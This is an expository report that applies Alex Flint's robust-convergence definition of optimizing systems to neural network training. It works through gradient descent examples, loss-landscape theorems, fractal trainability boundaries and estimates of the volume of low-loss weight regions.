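# Neural Network Training and Trained Networks as Optimizing Systems

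## The robust-convergence definition and how a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. This is optimization in the textbook sense, because it is a procedure for making a quantity, the error, small. It is less obvious that training counts as optimization in a wider sense that might also include a tree growing to its full height or a crew building a house, and even less obvious that the trained network optimizes anything.

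In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) offered a definition general enough to address both questions. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting states to a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. An earlier definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky focused on the end state, counting a process as optimization if it leaves the world in a condition that ranks high in some agent's preferences and would rarely come about by chance. Flint's criterion is recovery from disturbance, and this report calls his position the robust-convergence view.

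### A program for the square root of two

Flint's first example is a few lines of code that look for the number x at which (x² − 2)² is smallest. That expression is zero when x² equals 2. Its slope at any x, the gradient, is 4x(x² − 2). Where the slope is negative the expression falls as x grows, so the program raises x; where the slope is positive it lowers x. On each pass it computes

new x = x − (step size) × 4x(x² − 2)

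and it stops when the slope is nearly flat. This is gradient descent. Flint starts at 1.0 with a step size of 0.001, which takes more than a thousand passes. A step size of 0.05 gets there quickly enough to follow by hand. In the run below, someone opens a debugger after the third pass and overwrites the estimate with 0.5.

| Pass | Estimate | Gradient | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | −4.0000 | 1.2000 |
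| 2 | 1.2000 | −2.6880 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3344 | −1.1709 | 1.3929 (overwritten with 0.5) |
| 4 | 0.5000 | −3.5000 | 0.6750 |
| 5 | 0.6750 | −4.1698 | 0.8835 |
| 6 | 0.8835 | −4.3095 | 1.0990 |
| 7 | 1.0990 | −3.4827 | 1.2731 |
| 8 | 1.2731 | −1.9311 | 1.3697 |
| 9 | 1.3697 | −0.6796 | 1.4036 |

Without the overwrite, the next three estimates would have been 1.4096, 1.4133 and 1.4140. With it, the program needs more passes, and each pass computes a different value than it would have, but the estimates still converge to 1.41421. Most software does not recover like this. Flint observes that overwriting a central variable in a web server halfway through a request would probably cause a crash or a wrong answer.

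The configuration space is the set of all states the system could occupy, which in this example means, for now, every value the estimate could take. The target set is the small set of states the system moves towards, here the values very close to √2. The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up in the target set. A perturbation is an outside change to the system during the run, such as overwriting the estimate with 0.5.

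Flint's printed code does not reach √2 from every starting estimate, although he writes that the first estimate can be any number whatsoever. The expression has a second minimum at −√2, and a negative overwrite sends the estimate there. An overwrite of exactly 0 halts the program because the slope there is zero. Above about 22.4, each correction overshoots so far that the estimate swings between ever larger positive and negative values. The range of overwrites that return to √2 also depends on the step size. An overwrite of 3 returns to √2 when the step size is 0.001, but at 0.05 the first correction sends the estimate to −1.2 and it settles on the negative root. Flint also claimed that a disturbed run, given time to converge fully, would match an undisturbed one to the last bit. When a reader asked about the last digit, he conceded that most numerical algorithms are not that stable. His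 code stops anywhere within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the root, so the target set is a very short interval.

The example still holds despite this, because Flint says every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer heads for its original target, and his program's basin has one.

### Robustness, duality, retargetability

Optimizing systems differ in degree, and Flint describes them along three dimensions.

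A system's robustness is how many aspects of it can be disturbed, and how severely, before it stops moving toward the target set. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom after a shove, but not after someone reshapes the ball into a cube. If the system also includes a capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the ball can get there even with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts it over. The robot also adds new weak points, since one flipped bit in its code may disable it.

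By duality, Flint means how far the system splits into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and the ball split cleanly. A tree grows towards full size and sprouts again after someone cuts it at the trunk, but no single component drives the growth of the rest, so it does not split this way. In the square-root program, the loop optimizes the stored estimate, and the system tolerates changes to the estimate far better than changes to the loop.

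The last dimension, retargetability, is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target set while leaving it just as robust. Replacing the 2 in the gradient line with a 3 makes the program converge on √3 just as robustly. Changing a few memory cells can likewise make a robot move its vase to a different shelf. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley. Trees are in between, because changing the shape of their leaves would require editing the genes in all their cells at once.

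Some systems settle down and still fail the definition. Billiard balls moving on a table always come to rest, but if someone moves one ball while they are in motion, they stop in a different arrangement. Flint concludes that there is no set of target states that the balls still reach after the disturbance. This conclusion depends on describing the table only by the balls' positions. If the description also includes their speeds, "every ball at rest" is a very small part of the space of possible states, and the table reaches it from almost any start and after almost any nudge. Whether the table meets the definition therefore depends on which target the observer has in mind, and the same difficulty arises for training.

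### How gradient descent trains a network

Training applies the same subtraction rule to a much longer list of numbers. In place of (x² − 2)² there is a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is low when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. In place of one slope there is one for each weight, stating how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all of it in one backward sweep through the network. The program then multiplies the gradient by a step size, usually called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights:

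new weights = weights − (learning rate) × (gradient of the loss)

Evaluating the loss over an entire dataset at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time. Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w, and it is trained on two examples, one with the desired answer 2 and the other with 4. The average squared error is lowest at w = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example moves w from 3 to 2.8, while a step on the second moves it from 3 to 3.2. The process therefore keeps moving w within a band around 3 even after reaching the best value, and that band is its target set, if it has one at all.

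Before training starts, programmers normally initialize the weights by drawing them at random, on a scale that suits the size of each layer. The weights are random because two units in the same layer that began with identical weights would ordinarily receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other. The order in which examples arrive is also random. A pseudo-random number generator produces both the initial weights and the order, and a number called the seed fixes its output. Two runs with the same seed produce the same network if the software and hardware behave deterministically. A run with a different seed starts from different weights and uses the data in a different order.

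*The ground of optimization* includes a computer running gradient descent among its examples. Flint assumes that the objective is globally convex, shaped like a single bowl, so the algorithm is certain to reach the lowest point given enough time. The loss of an ordinary neural network is not convex. A summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted among the comments, extends the example to a general list of parameters by letting the target set contain every local minimum, meaning every point lower than its immediate surroundings. The definition allows this because Flint accepts target sets with many members, and accepts that a perturbation may change which member the system reaches, as when a pruned tree grows to full size with its branches in other places. The summary claims only that gradient descent will "probably" still work after someone overwrites the parameters, and whether it does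 for networks has to be tested by experiment.

In other respects, training fits the three dimensions about as well as the square-root program does. It is strongly dual, with code and data on one side and weights on the other. It is also easy to retarget. One line of code can swap the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, and the same process then moves toward a different set of weights.

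### Measuring "small"

Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin. In reply to one reader, he proposed using the relative size of the two to measure how much optimization is going on. A rock in a box, in an otherwise empty universe, scores zero because it stays wherever anyone puts it, so every state is a target. Flint takes another example, a capped bottle of water, from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who had used it against earlier definitions. The bottle also fails the size requirement. The cap keeps the water in, but a molecule placed outside does not come back, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

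Comparing the sizes of two sets requires a way to measure them. A later post, *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, illustrates the problem with a square-root algorithm. In an infinite space, "smaller" can lose its meaning, because a short interval around the root contains as many numbers as the entire positive line. Intuitively, the algorithm has still done some work. Length would distinguish the interval from the line, and volume would serve the same purpose for networks, but someone has to choose which measure to use.

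How the starting points are drawn can decide the result. If Flint's starting estimate is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 10, his program finds √2 practically every time. If it is drawn from all the positive numbers that a standard 64-bit variable can hold, each equally likely, the program finds √2 less than 2% of the time. Nearly half of those numbers are below about a billionth, where the slope is flat enough to trigger the stopping rule, and about as many are so large that the estimate diverges. "Most starting points" therefore has no meaning for a network until someone specifies how to draw the points.

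### Choosing the space and the target

A commenter under *The ground of optimization* found a way to inflate any system's score by adding dummy variables to its description and having the dynamics reset them all to zero at every step. With more dummy variables, the set of starting states grows without limit while the target set stays the same size, so the system looks like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. A less contrived example is a program that only sets one variable to zero repeatedly, which looks more powerful the bigger the variable is. The commenter considered requiring the simplest adequate description, but thought the result would still depend on one's prior assumptions. The commenter wanted a guarantee that two observers with different descriptions would always agree to within a constant factor, but suspected that none exists.

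The closest the essay comes to an answer is Flint's insistence on physical states. For the computer running gradient descent, he takes the configuration space to be every arrangement of the machine's atoms, and the basin to be every arrangement in which a working computer is executing the algorithm. His reason is that a number in memory is inert and changes only when something else changes it. This rules out variables that exist only in the analyst's notation, but not physically real ones, and training has many of those. For example, many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight with no influence on the output drifts to zero from wherever it began. Adding a million such weights would enlarge the basin without making the network better at anything. Comparisons between systems are therefore safe only when the configuration space stays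 fixed, and an absolute figure for the "amount" of optimization is suspect.

The target set is open to the same sort of manipulation. Flint holds that a satellite is not an optimizing system, since it does not return to its old orbit after a push. One reader posted a reply from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who argued that if the target is "a scorched pile of junk" on the ground, a satellite qualifies just as a ball in a valley does, because atmospheric drag brings it down from a wide range of orbits. In the extreme case, one could wait to see what a system did and then call that its target. *Defining optimization*, a later discussion of the same problem, does not regard this as a serious threat, but it requires a good definition to make clear why.

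Perturbations can rule out some supposed targets. If the target is the exact place where one undisturbed run stopped, a second run with a push in the middle will usually stop somewhere else, as with the billiard balls. But a push doesn't rule out "all balls at rest" as a target, because the balls still come to rest afterward.

Other readers wanted to drop target sets and rank states by a utility function, a score that the system tends to raise. One of them gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, and so has a direction but no destination. Flint answered that an observer who is free to pick the ranking can describe every system as climbing one, and that he wanted a definition that picks out systems that get back on track after a disturbance. He later allowed that a ranking might work if it came with a measure of how tightly it constrains the system. The training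 loss is a ranking of states. It defines a target set only once someone chooses a threshold, and a lenient threshold makes the target set large and easy to hit. The loss is part of the training program, so an observer cannot invent it afterwards to suit the outcome, but the threshold can be chosen that way unless the experimenter fixes it before the run.

### Whether perturbations add anything to "attractor"

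A critical review of *The ground of optimization*, also posted beneath it, calls the clause about perturbations redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the system still reaches the target set, by the definition of a basin. If the perturbation moves the system outside the basin, the definition does not cover what happens. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that evolve by a fixed rule. Flint had written that his concept is very close to that of an attractor, but that he did not know whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions and not others. The reviewer replied that it routinely does.

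The reviewer is right whenever the description of the state is complete. After the overwrite, the square-root program is in the same state as one that began at 0.5, so anyone who knows the basin knows how the run will end. The argument fits training less well when people describe the state by the weights alone, as they usually do. Training programs commonly lower the learning rate as they go, and many also keep running averages of past gradients. The same weights can therefore lead to one result early in a run and another near its end, when the steps may be too short to undo a large disturbance. The reviewer's argument holds again if the state includes the learning rate and the averages. If it includes only the weights, convergence from many starts and recovery in the middle of a run are separate findings that each need their own evidence.

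The test is easy to pass. A reader asked whether placing a large black hole in a galaxy creates a system that optimizes for a large black hole. Flint said yes, and added that for this reason his definition is not yet a good account of agency. The reviewer explained that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to learn, whereas an optimizing system only needs to converge in the world it is in.

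### Training and the trained network

During training, the weights change while the loss function stays fixed. The natural candidate for a target set is the set of weights with low loss. The first of the two questions is whether this system reaches that set from a broad range of starting weights and returns to it after perturbations.

The weights stop changing when training ends. If someone overwrites a weight in a frozen network, meaning a trained network whose weights are no longer updated, the weight keeps its new value because no process remains to move it back. So if a frozen network is part of an optimizing system, something other than the weights must be converging, such as the network's internal activity, the text it has written so far, or the surroundings in which it acts. Showing that training is an optimizing system therefore doesn't settle whether a frozen network is part of one,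 because the second question involves a different configuration space and different perturbations.

The product of an optimizing system may or may not be an optimizing system itself, as Flint's examples show. If someone removes a wall while a crew is building a house, the crew will put it back, but once the crew has gone for good, a missing wall stays missing. Flint notes that although natural selection may have brought a tree into being, the tree itself drives its growth, in its own soil and light. He compares a network that identifies faces in a single pass to the house. Even if a network is like the tree, an observer can't tell from the training loss what it converges on, and would have to disturb the network while it runs and watch where it goes.

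## From which starting points gradient descent reaches low loss

The size of training's basin depends on what the training system includes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a dynamical system in which the weights are the state, the update rule changes that state, and the training data are the surroundings. Flint's system would also include the computer and the code. Most of this section varies only the weights, so the basin is the set of starting weights from which training reaches low loss. A different learning rate or dataset gives a different basin.

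### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight w1 and multiplies the result by a second weight w2. It has one training example, with input 1 and desired output 1, so its loss is

L = (w1 w2 − 1)²

and the two slopes are 2(w1 w2 − 1)w2 for the first weight and 2(w1 w2 − 1)w1 for the second. The loss is zero wherever the weights multiply to 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−4, −0.25). These points form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

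Suppose first that the steps are infinitely small, an idealization called gradient flow. Each weight then changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, with the same factor for both, so w1² and w2² always rise or fall by the same amount. The difference w1² − w2² therefore keeps its starting value, which lets us predict where a run will end. A run from (2, 0) keeps a difference of 4, so the only zero-loss point it can reach is about (2.06, 0.49).

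Now suppose someone overwrites the first weight with 1 and leaves the second at 0.49. The difference drops to about 0.76, and the flow returns to the curve near (1.21, 0.83). The loss returns to its earlier value, but the weights do not. The system therefore passes Flint's test if the target set is the whole curve, but fails if it is the single point (2.06, 0.49).

Starts with w2 exactly equal to −w1 never reach the curve, because both weights shrink towards (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights grow together and rises if one grows while the other becomes equally negative. Under gradient flow, every start off the line w2 = −w1 reaches zero loss. A line has no area, so a start drawn at random from a spread-out distribution has zero probability of lying on it.

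A real program runs for a limited number of steps, so starting points in a thin strip around the line also fail to reach low loss in time. Near the saddle, with a learning rate of 0.05, the sum w1 + w2 grows by about 10% per step, so a run that starts at (1, −0.999999) spends well over a hundred steps there before its loss falls much. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey of problems of this type, cautions that convergence with probability one need not be fast.

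### Saddles in larger networks

A network with millions of weights can have many saddles. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any particular strict saddle, meaning a point of zero slope where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The theorem requires the loss to have continuous second derivatives and a limit on how fast its gradient can change from place to place. This limit is usually written L, though it is unrelated to the loss above, and the step size must be below 1/L. The starting weights must come from a distribution that gives no probability to sets of zero volume.

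The proof generalizes what happens on the line w2 = −w1. Close to a saddle, any displacement in a downward-curving direction grows with each step, so only starts with no such displacement can settle there, and those starts have zero volume. Running the steps backwards from them gives the more distant starts that reach the saddle. If the step size is below 1/L, no two weight settings move to the same place, so every step can be reversed. Reversing steps also keeps a zero-volume set at zero volume, so the more distant starts have zero volume too.

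Even the two-weight loss violates these assumptions, since its gradient changes ever faster as the weights grow and no single limit L exists. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to some losses without such a limit and to saddles that are not isolated from one another. Many networks depart further from the assumptions because they use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. This creates kinks where the second derivatives do not exist.

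Gradient descent may also avoid saddles but converge to a local minimum with high loss. For linear networks, which like the two-weight example have no nonlinear units, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost all starting weights.

ReLU networks can get stuck from a set of starting points that has volume. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no bias terms, and inputs that are all positive, such as pixel brightness. If every first-layer weight is negative, every hidden unit outputs zero on every example. The gradient is then zero, so the weights never move. A small change to the weights leaves the units at zero, so this region has volume, unlike the line w2 = −w1. The usual random initialization avoids the region only because it is extremely unlikely to make thousands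 of weights negative at once.

### What width guarantees

The strongest guarantees that training reaches zero loss apply to very wide networks. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a squared-error loss. The first-layer weights are drawn from a normal distribution, each output weight is set at random to 1 or −1, and only the first layer is trained. If no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability over the random draw, the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

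Du and colleagues track the network's predictions instead of its weights. The predictions change at a rate equal to a matrix times the remaining errors. Each entry of the matrix depends on how similar two training inputs are and on how many hidden units are active for both. As long as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above zero, every pattern of errors decays. This eigenvalue is above zero with high probability when the initial weights are random. In a wide network, small changes to each unit's weights are enough to correct the output, so few units switch on or off and the matrix hardly changes during training. Du and colleagues credit Jacot and co-authors (2018) with a related result for infinitely wide networks with smooth units, in which a fixed matrix of this type describes training over any finite time.

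A second approach gives a condition that can be checked on the two-weight example. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, use an inequality that they call PL*:

(length of the gradient)² ≥ μ × loss

for some positive number μ. Where it holds, the slope can vanish only if the loss is zero, so no saddle or bad local minimum can stop the run. If it holds throughout a large enough ball around the starting weights, the ball contains a zero-loss point, and gradient descent with suitable steps approaches one exponentially fast. For the two-weight loss, the squared gradient is exactly 4(w1² + w2²) times the loss. The condition therefore breaks down only around (0, 0), which is where the bad line leads.

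Liu and colleagues use a counting argument to argue that large networks resemble this example. Each training example places one constraint on the weights, or several if the network has several outputs. When there are many more weights than constraints, the settings where the condition fails altogether should form a thin set, and problems should arise only near that set. They claim that the condition holds on most, but not all, of weight space, and they prove that wide networks with smooth units satisfy it near a random start. The same counting explains why zero-loss points form a curve or surface and are not isolated.

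These theorems assume conditions far from those used in practice. The width in the theorem of Du and colleagues grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would need about 10¹⁸ hidden units, ignoring constants and other factors. The step size must also shrink with the square of the number of examples. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lowered the required width to roughly the third power, or about a billion units for 1,000 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For classifiers, Ji and Telgarsky's *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) proved that the width need only grow with powers of the logarithm of the number of examples, provided a margin separates the classes. Training a deep linear network can take exponentially longer as layers are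 added, but *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proved that enough width removes this slowdown.

The largest models may not meet the counting condition. Liu and colleagues note that the training datasets for these models are so large that perhaps no setting of the weights fits all the data. They conjecture that the inequality holds as long as the loss is above some threshold, and that training usually stops before the loss falls below it.

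The guarantees also apply only near a random starting point, so they do not cover weights overwritten with arbitrary values. For ordinary networks, the best evidence of a broad basin is that programmers repeatedly reach low loss from new random starting weights. The theorems make this less surprising, but they do not predict it for a particular network.

### Where the basin ends

The scale of the starting weights can decide whether a network trains. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by He and co-authors (2015) in which a network converged from one random initialization but not from another, although the two normal distributions used to draw the weights differed in only one parameter. A common cause of such failures is saturation, which Glorot and Bengio studied in 2010. Some units have an S-shaped response that is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Starting weights that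 are too large push these units onto the flat parts, where the slopes are tiny and learning nearly stops. As with the switched-off ReLU units, a saturated network is stuck or nearly stuck throughout a region of nonzero volume.

The learning rate sets another edge. Starting the two-weight network at (2, 0) with different learning rates gives:

| Learning rate | End of the run from (2, 0) |
|---|---|
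| Infinitely small | (2.06, 0.49) |
| 0.05 | (2.04, 0.49) |
| 0.2 | (1.83, 0.55) |
| 0.4 | (−0.98, −1.02) |
| 0.42 | None: the weights grow without limit |

At a learning rate of 0.4, the run cannot settle near (2.06, 0.49) because the loss curves too sharply there for such large steps. It overshoots several times and ends on the other branch of the curve, where both weights are negative.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, derived the exact limit for losses of this form. In the notation used here, with s for w1² + w2² at the start, almost every start reaches zero loss if the learning rate is below both 1/2 and

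4 / (s + √(s² − 16(w1 w2 − 1)))

and fails to reach it if the learning rate is above either. From (2, 0) the limit is about 0.414. The formula also gives the basin for a fixed learning rate. Gradient flow reaches the curve from almost the entire plane, but with a learning rate of 0.05 the basin is a bounded region around the origin, and a run from (7, 0) diverges.

Near the edge of that region, the endpoint is unpredictable. Liang and Montúfar proved that any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains some starting points that lead to zero-loss points arbitrarily far out along the curve and others that lead to the saddle. They attribute this to folding, in which long steps send several different weight settings to the same place. The step-size condition in the saddle theorem rules out folding. The edge is smooth in this example, but adding a penalty on large weights to the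 loss, which amounts to weight decay, makes it a fractal, with detail at every scale.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found by experiment that the border between settings where training converges and settings where it diverges is fractal in small networks. He repeatedly trained a network with 16 hidden units from the same starting weights on the same data, varying only the learning rates of its two layers, and coloured each pair of rates by the outcome. He then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and found new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude. Fractal borders also appeared with random batches, with ReLU units, and when one axis of the picture was the average value of the starting weights.

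A run could fall on the converging side of the border in these pictures without reaching low loss. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Sohl-Dickstein counted a run as converging if its last 20 losses averaged less than its initial loss. A run that improved slightly and then stalled would have counted. He also chose the regions to magnify by hand, and he points out that the border is not fractal everywhere. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, for instance, training reduces to ordinary linear regression. Fractal borders can also arise without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced them by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss, and they appeared once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

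Liang and Montúfar studied the starting weights of a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On a flat slice through the space of starting weights, the points from which training reached the lowest loss lay in fractal patterns among points from which it reached worse solutions or diverged.

Training can still count as an optimizing system if its basin has a fractal edge, because Flint requires the basin to be broad but doesn't restrict the shape of its edge. But a fractal edge makes robustness harder to state as a single number, because a small change to the starting weights or the learning rate is harmless far from the edge, while a much smaller change near it can determine whether the run converges. Programmers often work near the edge because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the learning rates that perform best tend to be close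 to unstable ones.

### When the loss has no lowest point

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss may have no best setting of the weights, even in a very simple case.

Suppose a classifier has two weights and two examples, a cat with inputs (1, 1) and a dog with inputs (−1, 1). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of "cat" that approaches 1 for large positive scores and 0 for large negative ones. The total loss is

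ln(1 + e^−(w1 + w2)) + ln(1 + e^−(w1 − w2))

At weights (1, 0) both answers are right and the loss is 0.63. At (5, 0) the loss is 0.013, and at (10, 0) it is 0.00009. The examples are separable, meaning that some weights get every label right. Doubling any such weights doubles every score, which makes every correct answer more confident and lowers the loss. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero.

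Gradient descent on this loss never converges. The first weight keeps growing, but ever more slowly, taking roughly 150 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5. The loss has no minima, so a target set made up of minima would be empty.

One way to define a target that the run does reach is to choose a loss threshold in advance. With a threshold of 0.01, the target set includes (5.3, 0) and every point further out along that line, and a run with small steps gets below the threshold in finite time and stays there. Another way is to use the direction of the weights as the target. The weight w2 shrinks towards zero whatever its starting value, so the ratio of w2 to w1 goes to zero and the weights point more and more nearly along (1, 0), even though their length never converges.

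This case also shows a limit of the theorem on saddles, which rules out saddles as endpoints but doesn't guarantee that there is an endpoint. To show that one exists, Lee and colleagues give a condition under which all weights with loss below any given level lie in a bounded region, and they say it holds in most machine learning applications. Cross-entropy on separable data violates this condition, and so does the two-weight loss, whose zero-loss curve extends to infinity. Penalizing large weights gives both losses a minimum at finite weights, but it also makes the edge of the basin fractal for the two-weight loss.

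### Overwriting weights, code and data

The two-weight program has the same duality as the square-root program, in that its weights tolerate changes far better than its code does. With a learning rate of 0.05, overwriting w1 with 1 does no lasting harm, but changing the minus sign in the update line to a plus makes the program increase the loss, without limit from almost every start. The learning rate tolerates changes less well than the weights but better than the code. Changing it from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the endpoint, and changing it to 0.42 ruins the run from (2, 0).

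By contrast, changing the desired output from 1 to −1 moves the zero-loss curve to w1 w2 = −1, and the run from (2, 0) then ends near (2.06, −0.49). The new system is a mirror image of the old one, with a basin of the same size and the same resistance to overwritten weights, so this change counts as retargeting in the strict sense.

Changing the training data can make a large network fit different labels, even meaningless ones. According to Du and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors (2016) replaced the true labels in a training set with random ones and found that gradient methods still brought the training loss to zero. The networks had enough weights to fit either set of labels.

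Retargeting can also happen by accident. *The ground of optimization* describes how flipping a sign in the code of its valley robot would make the robot work to place the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. In 2019, OpenAI was using human preferences to fine-tune a trained language model towards text that people rate highly, and a sign error in the code sent training towards the opposite target. Gradient descent follows the loss it is given, so it can correct overwritten weights if the loss has not changed, but it cannot correct an error in the loss itself.

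## How much of weight space has low loss

Flint requires the target set to be small relative to the basin. In training, the target set is the weights with low loss, and the basin is the starting weights from which gradient descent reaches them. Their relative size depends heavily on the measure used. The loss of the two-weight network, (w1 w2 − 1)², is zero along a curve, which has no area. If the target set instead includes every setting with a loss below 0.01, it is a band around the curve where the product of the weights lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The band narrows away from the origin, but so slowly that its total area is infinite.

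Suppose a program draws both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0. With a standard deviation of 1, they land in the low-loss band about 2.7% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they land there less than once in 10^40 draws. In both cases, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the band from practically every starting point. The band has infinite area, but its share of weight space depends on the distribution, even when the loss and threshold stay the same.

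### Counting free directions

Suppose a network has D weights and n training examples, each with a single number as the desired output. As in the counting argument of Liu and colleagues, each example places one constraint on the weights, which normally removes one dimension from the set of exact solutions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when D is larger than n and the units are smooth, the exact solutions form a smooth set of dimension D − n. The result sometimes requires changing the desired outputs by an arbitrarily small amount to rule out coincidences such as two surfaces that touch without crossing.

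The theorem allows the set to be empty, but Cooper showed separately that solutions exist for feedforward networks with a certain type of smooth unit if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), predicts that solutions exist at much smaller widths. It also gives the dimension as D − bn for networks with b outputs. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) states that the weights can move in at least D − n directions without changing the loss.

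With a million weights and a thousand examples, the set of exact solutions has 999,000 dimensions, or 99.9% of the total, so measured by dimension the target is nearly as large as the whole space. Comparing dimensions is even less informative if the target is everything below a loss threshold. Any small enough change to an exact solution keeps the loss below the threshold, so the target has all million dimensions, as the basin does.

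The count also fails for many ordinary classifiers. Fitting ten outputs for each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 imposes 500,000 constraints, more than the number of weights in some small networks. Such networks may still reach a low loss, but the theorem does not describe the region where they do.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) compares the number of subspaces made up of exact solutions with the number made up of saddles and similar points, where training might stall. It starts from the smallest network that can fit the data exactly and adds units. The solutions of the enlarged two-layer network form a connected union of flat subspaces. With only a few extra units, the solution subspaces are greatly outnumbered by the others, and the paper calls the set of solutions "tiny". With many extra units, the solution subspaces outnumber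 the others, and the paper calls the set "huge". Because the comparison only counts subspaces, it does not give the probability that a random starting point lies on or near a solution.

### The chance of drawing a solution

A natural measure of the low-loss region's volume is the probability that a random initialization lands in it. Suppose a million weights must satisfy 1,000 constraints, and 1% of starting points satisfy each constraint closely enough, independently of the others. The probability of satisfying them all is 0.01^1000, or 10^−2000. The region can be this small and still have 999,000 free directions, because those directions don't reduce the probability, while each of the other 1,000 reduces it by a factor of 100.

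Real constraints are not independent, since a network that recognizes one photograph of a cat is more likely to recognize a similar one. A counting argument does not assume independence. For a fixed set of 50,000 photographs and ten possible labels, there are 10^50,000 possible lists of labels. Except when there are ties, each setting of the weights gives every photograph one most probable label, and so produces exactly one of these lists. The probabilities of the lists add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 10^−50,000 for any architecture and any way the program draws the weights.

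The weights that fit a randomly chosen list of labels therefore almost certainly occupy a minute part of weight space. Yet Zhang and co-authors found that gradient methods can fit random labels, a result that random initialization alone would essentially never produce. The argument doesn't limit the share of weight space for any particular list, however, and the weights that fit the correct labels may occupy a much larger share than those that fit a random list.

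### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure that probability for real networks. They start from a trained network, the anchor, and consider all the weight settings reachable from it in a straight line without a chosen loss function rising above a cutoff. This region is star-shaped, meaning that the straight line from the anchor to any point in the region stays inside it.

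Their cost function is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the anchor's and is zero if they are identical. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that divergence, the anchor assigns about 1% more probability than the altered network, as a geometric average, to outputs sampled from the anchor. The region within this cutoff therefore contains only networks whose predictions nearly match the anchor's, whereas the low-loss region also contains networks that do equally well with different predictions.

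To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the cost reaches the cutoff. In two dimensions, the area of a star-shaped region is π times the average of r² over all directions. With D weights, the volume is a known constant times the average of r^D. They adapted this estimator from Huang and co-authors (2020), who had applied it to the loss.

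With many weights, the estimate is almost always far too small. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 from its center along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. A random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes, so a line from the center in that direction leaves the ellipsoid after about 1.41. The estimate is the volume of a ball of that radius, which is too small by a factor of 7.07^1000, or about 850 orders of magnitude.

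The average over all directions would give the exact volume, but it depends on rare directions that point almost entirely along the long axes. No realistic sample contains any of these, so the estimate tends to be too low. Large overestimates are very unlikely. Because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, the probability that it is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k.

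Preconditioning is a partial remedy that favours the long directions and then corrects for this bias. In the example, this means multiplying each direction's components along the long axes by 10 and dividing the others by 10. This is equivalent to measuring the ellipsoid in coordinates where it is a ball of radius 10, so every direction gives the exact volume.

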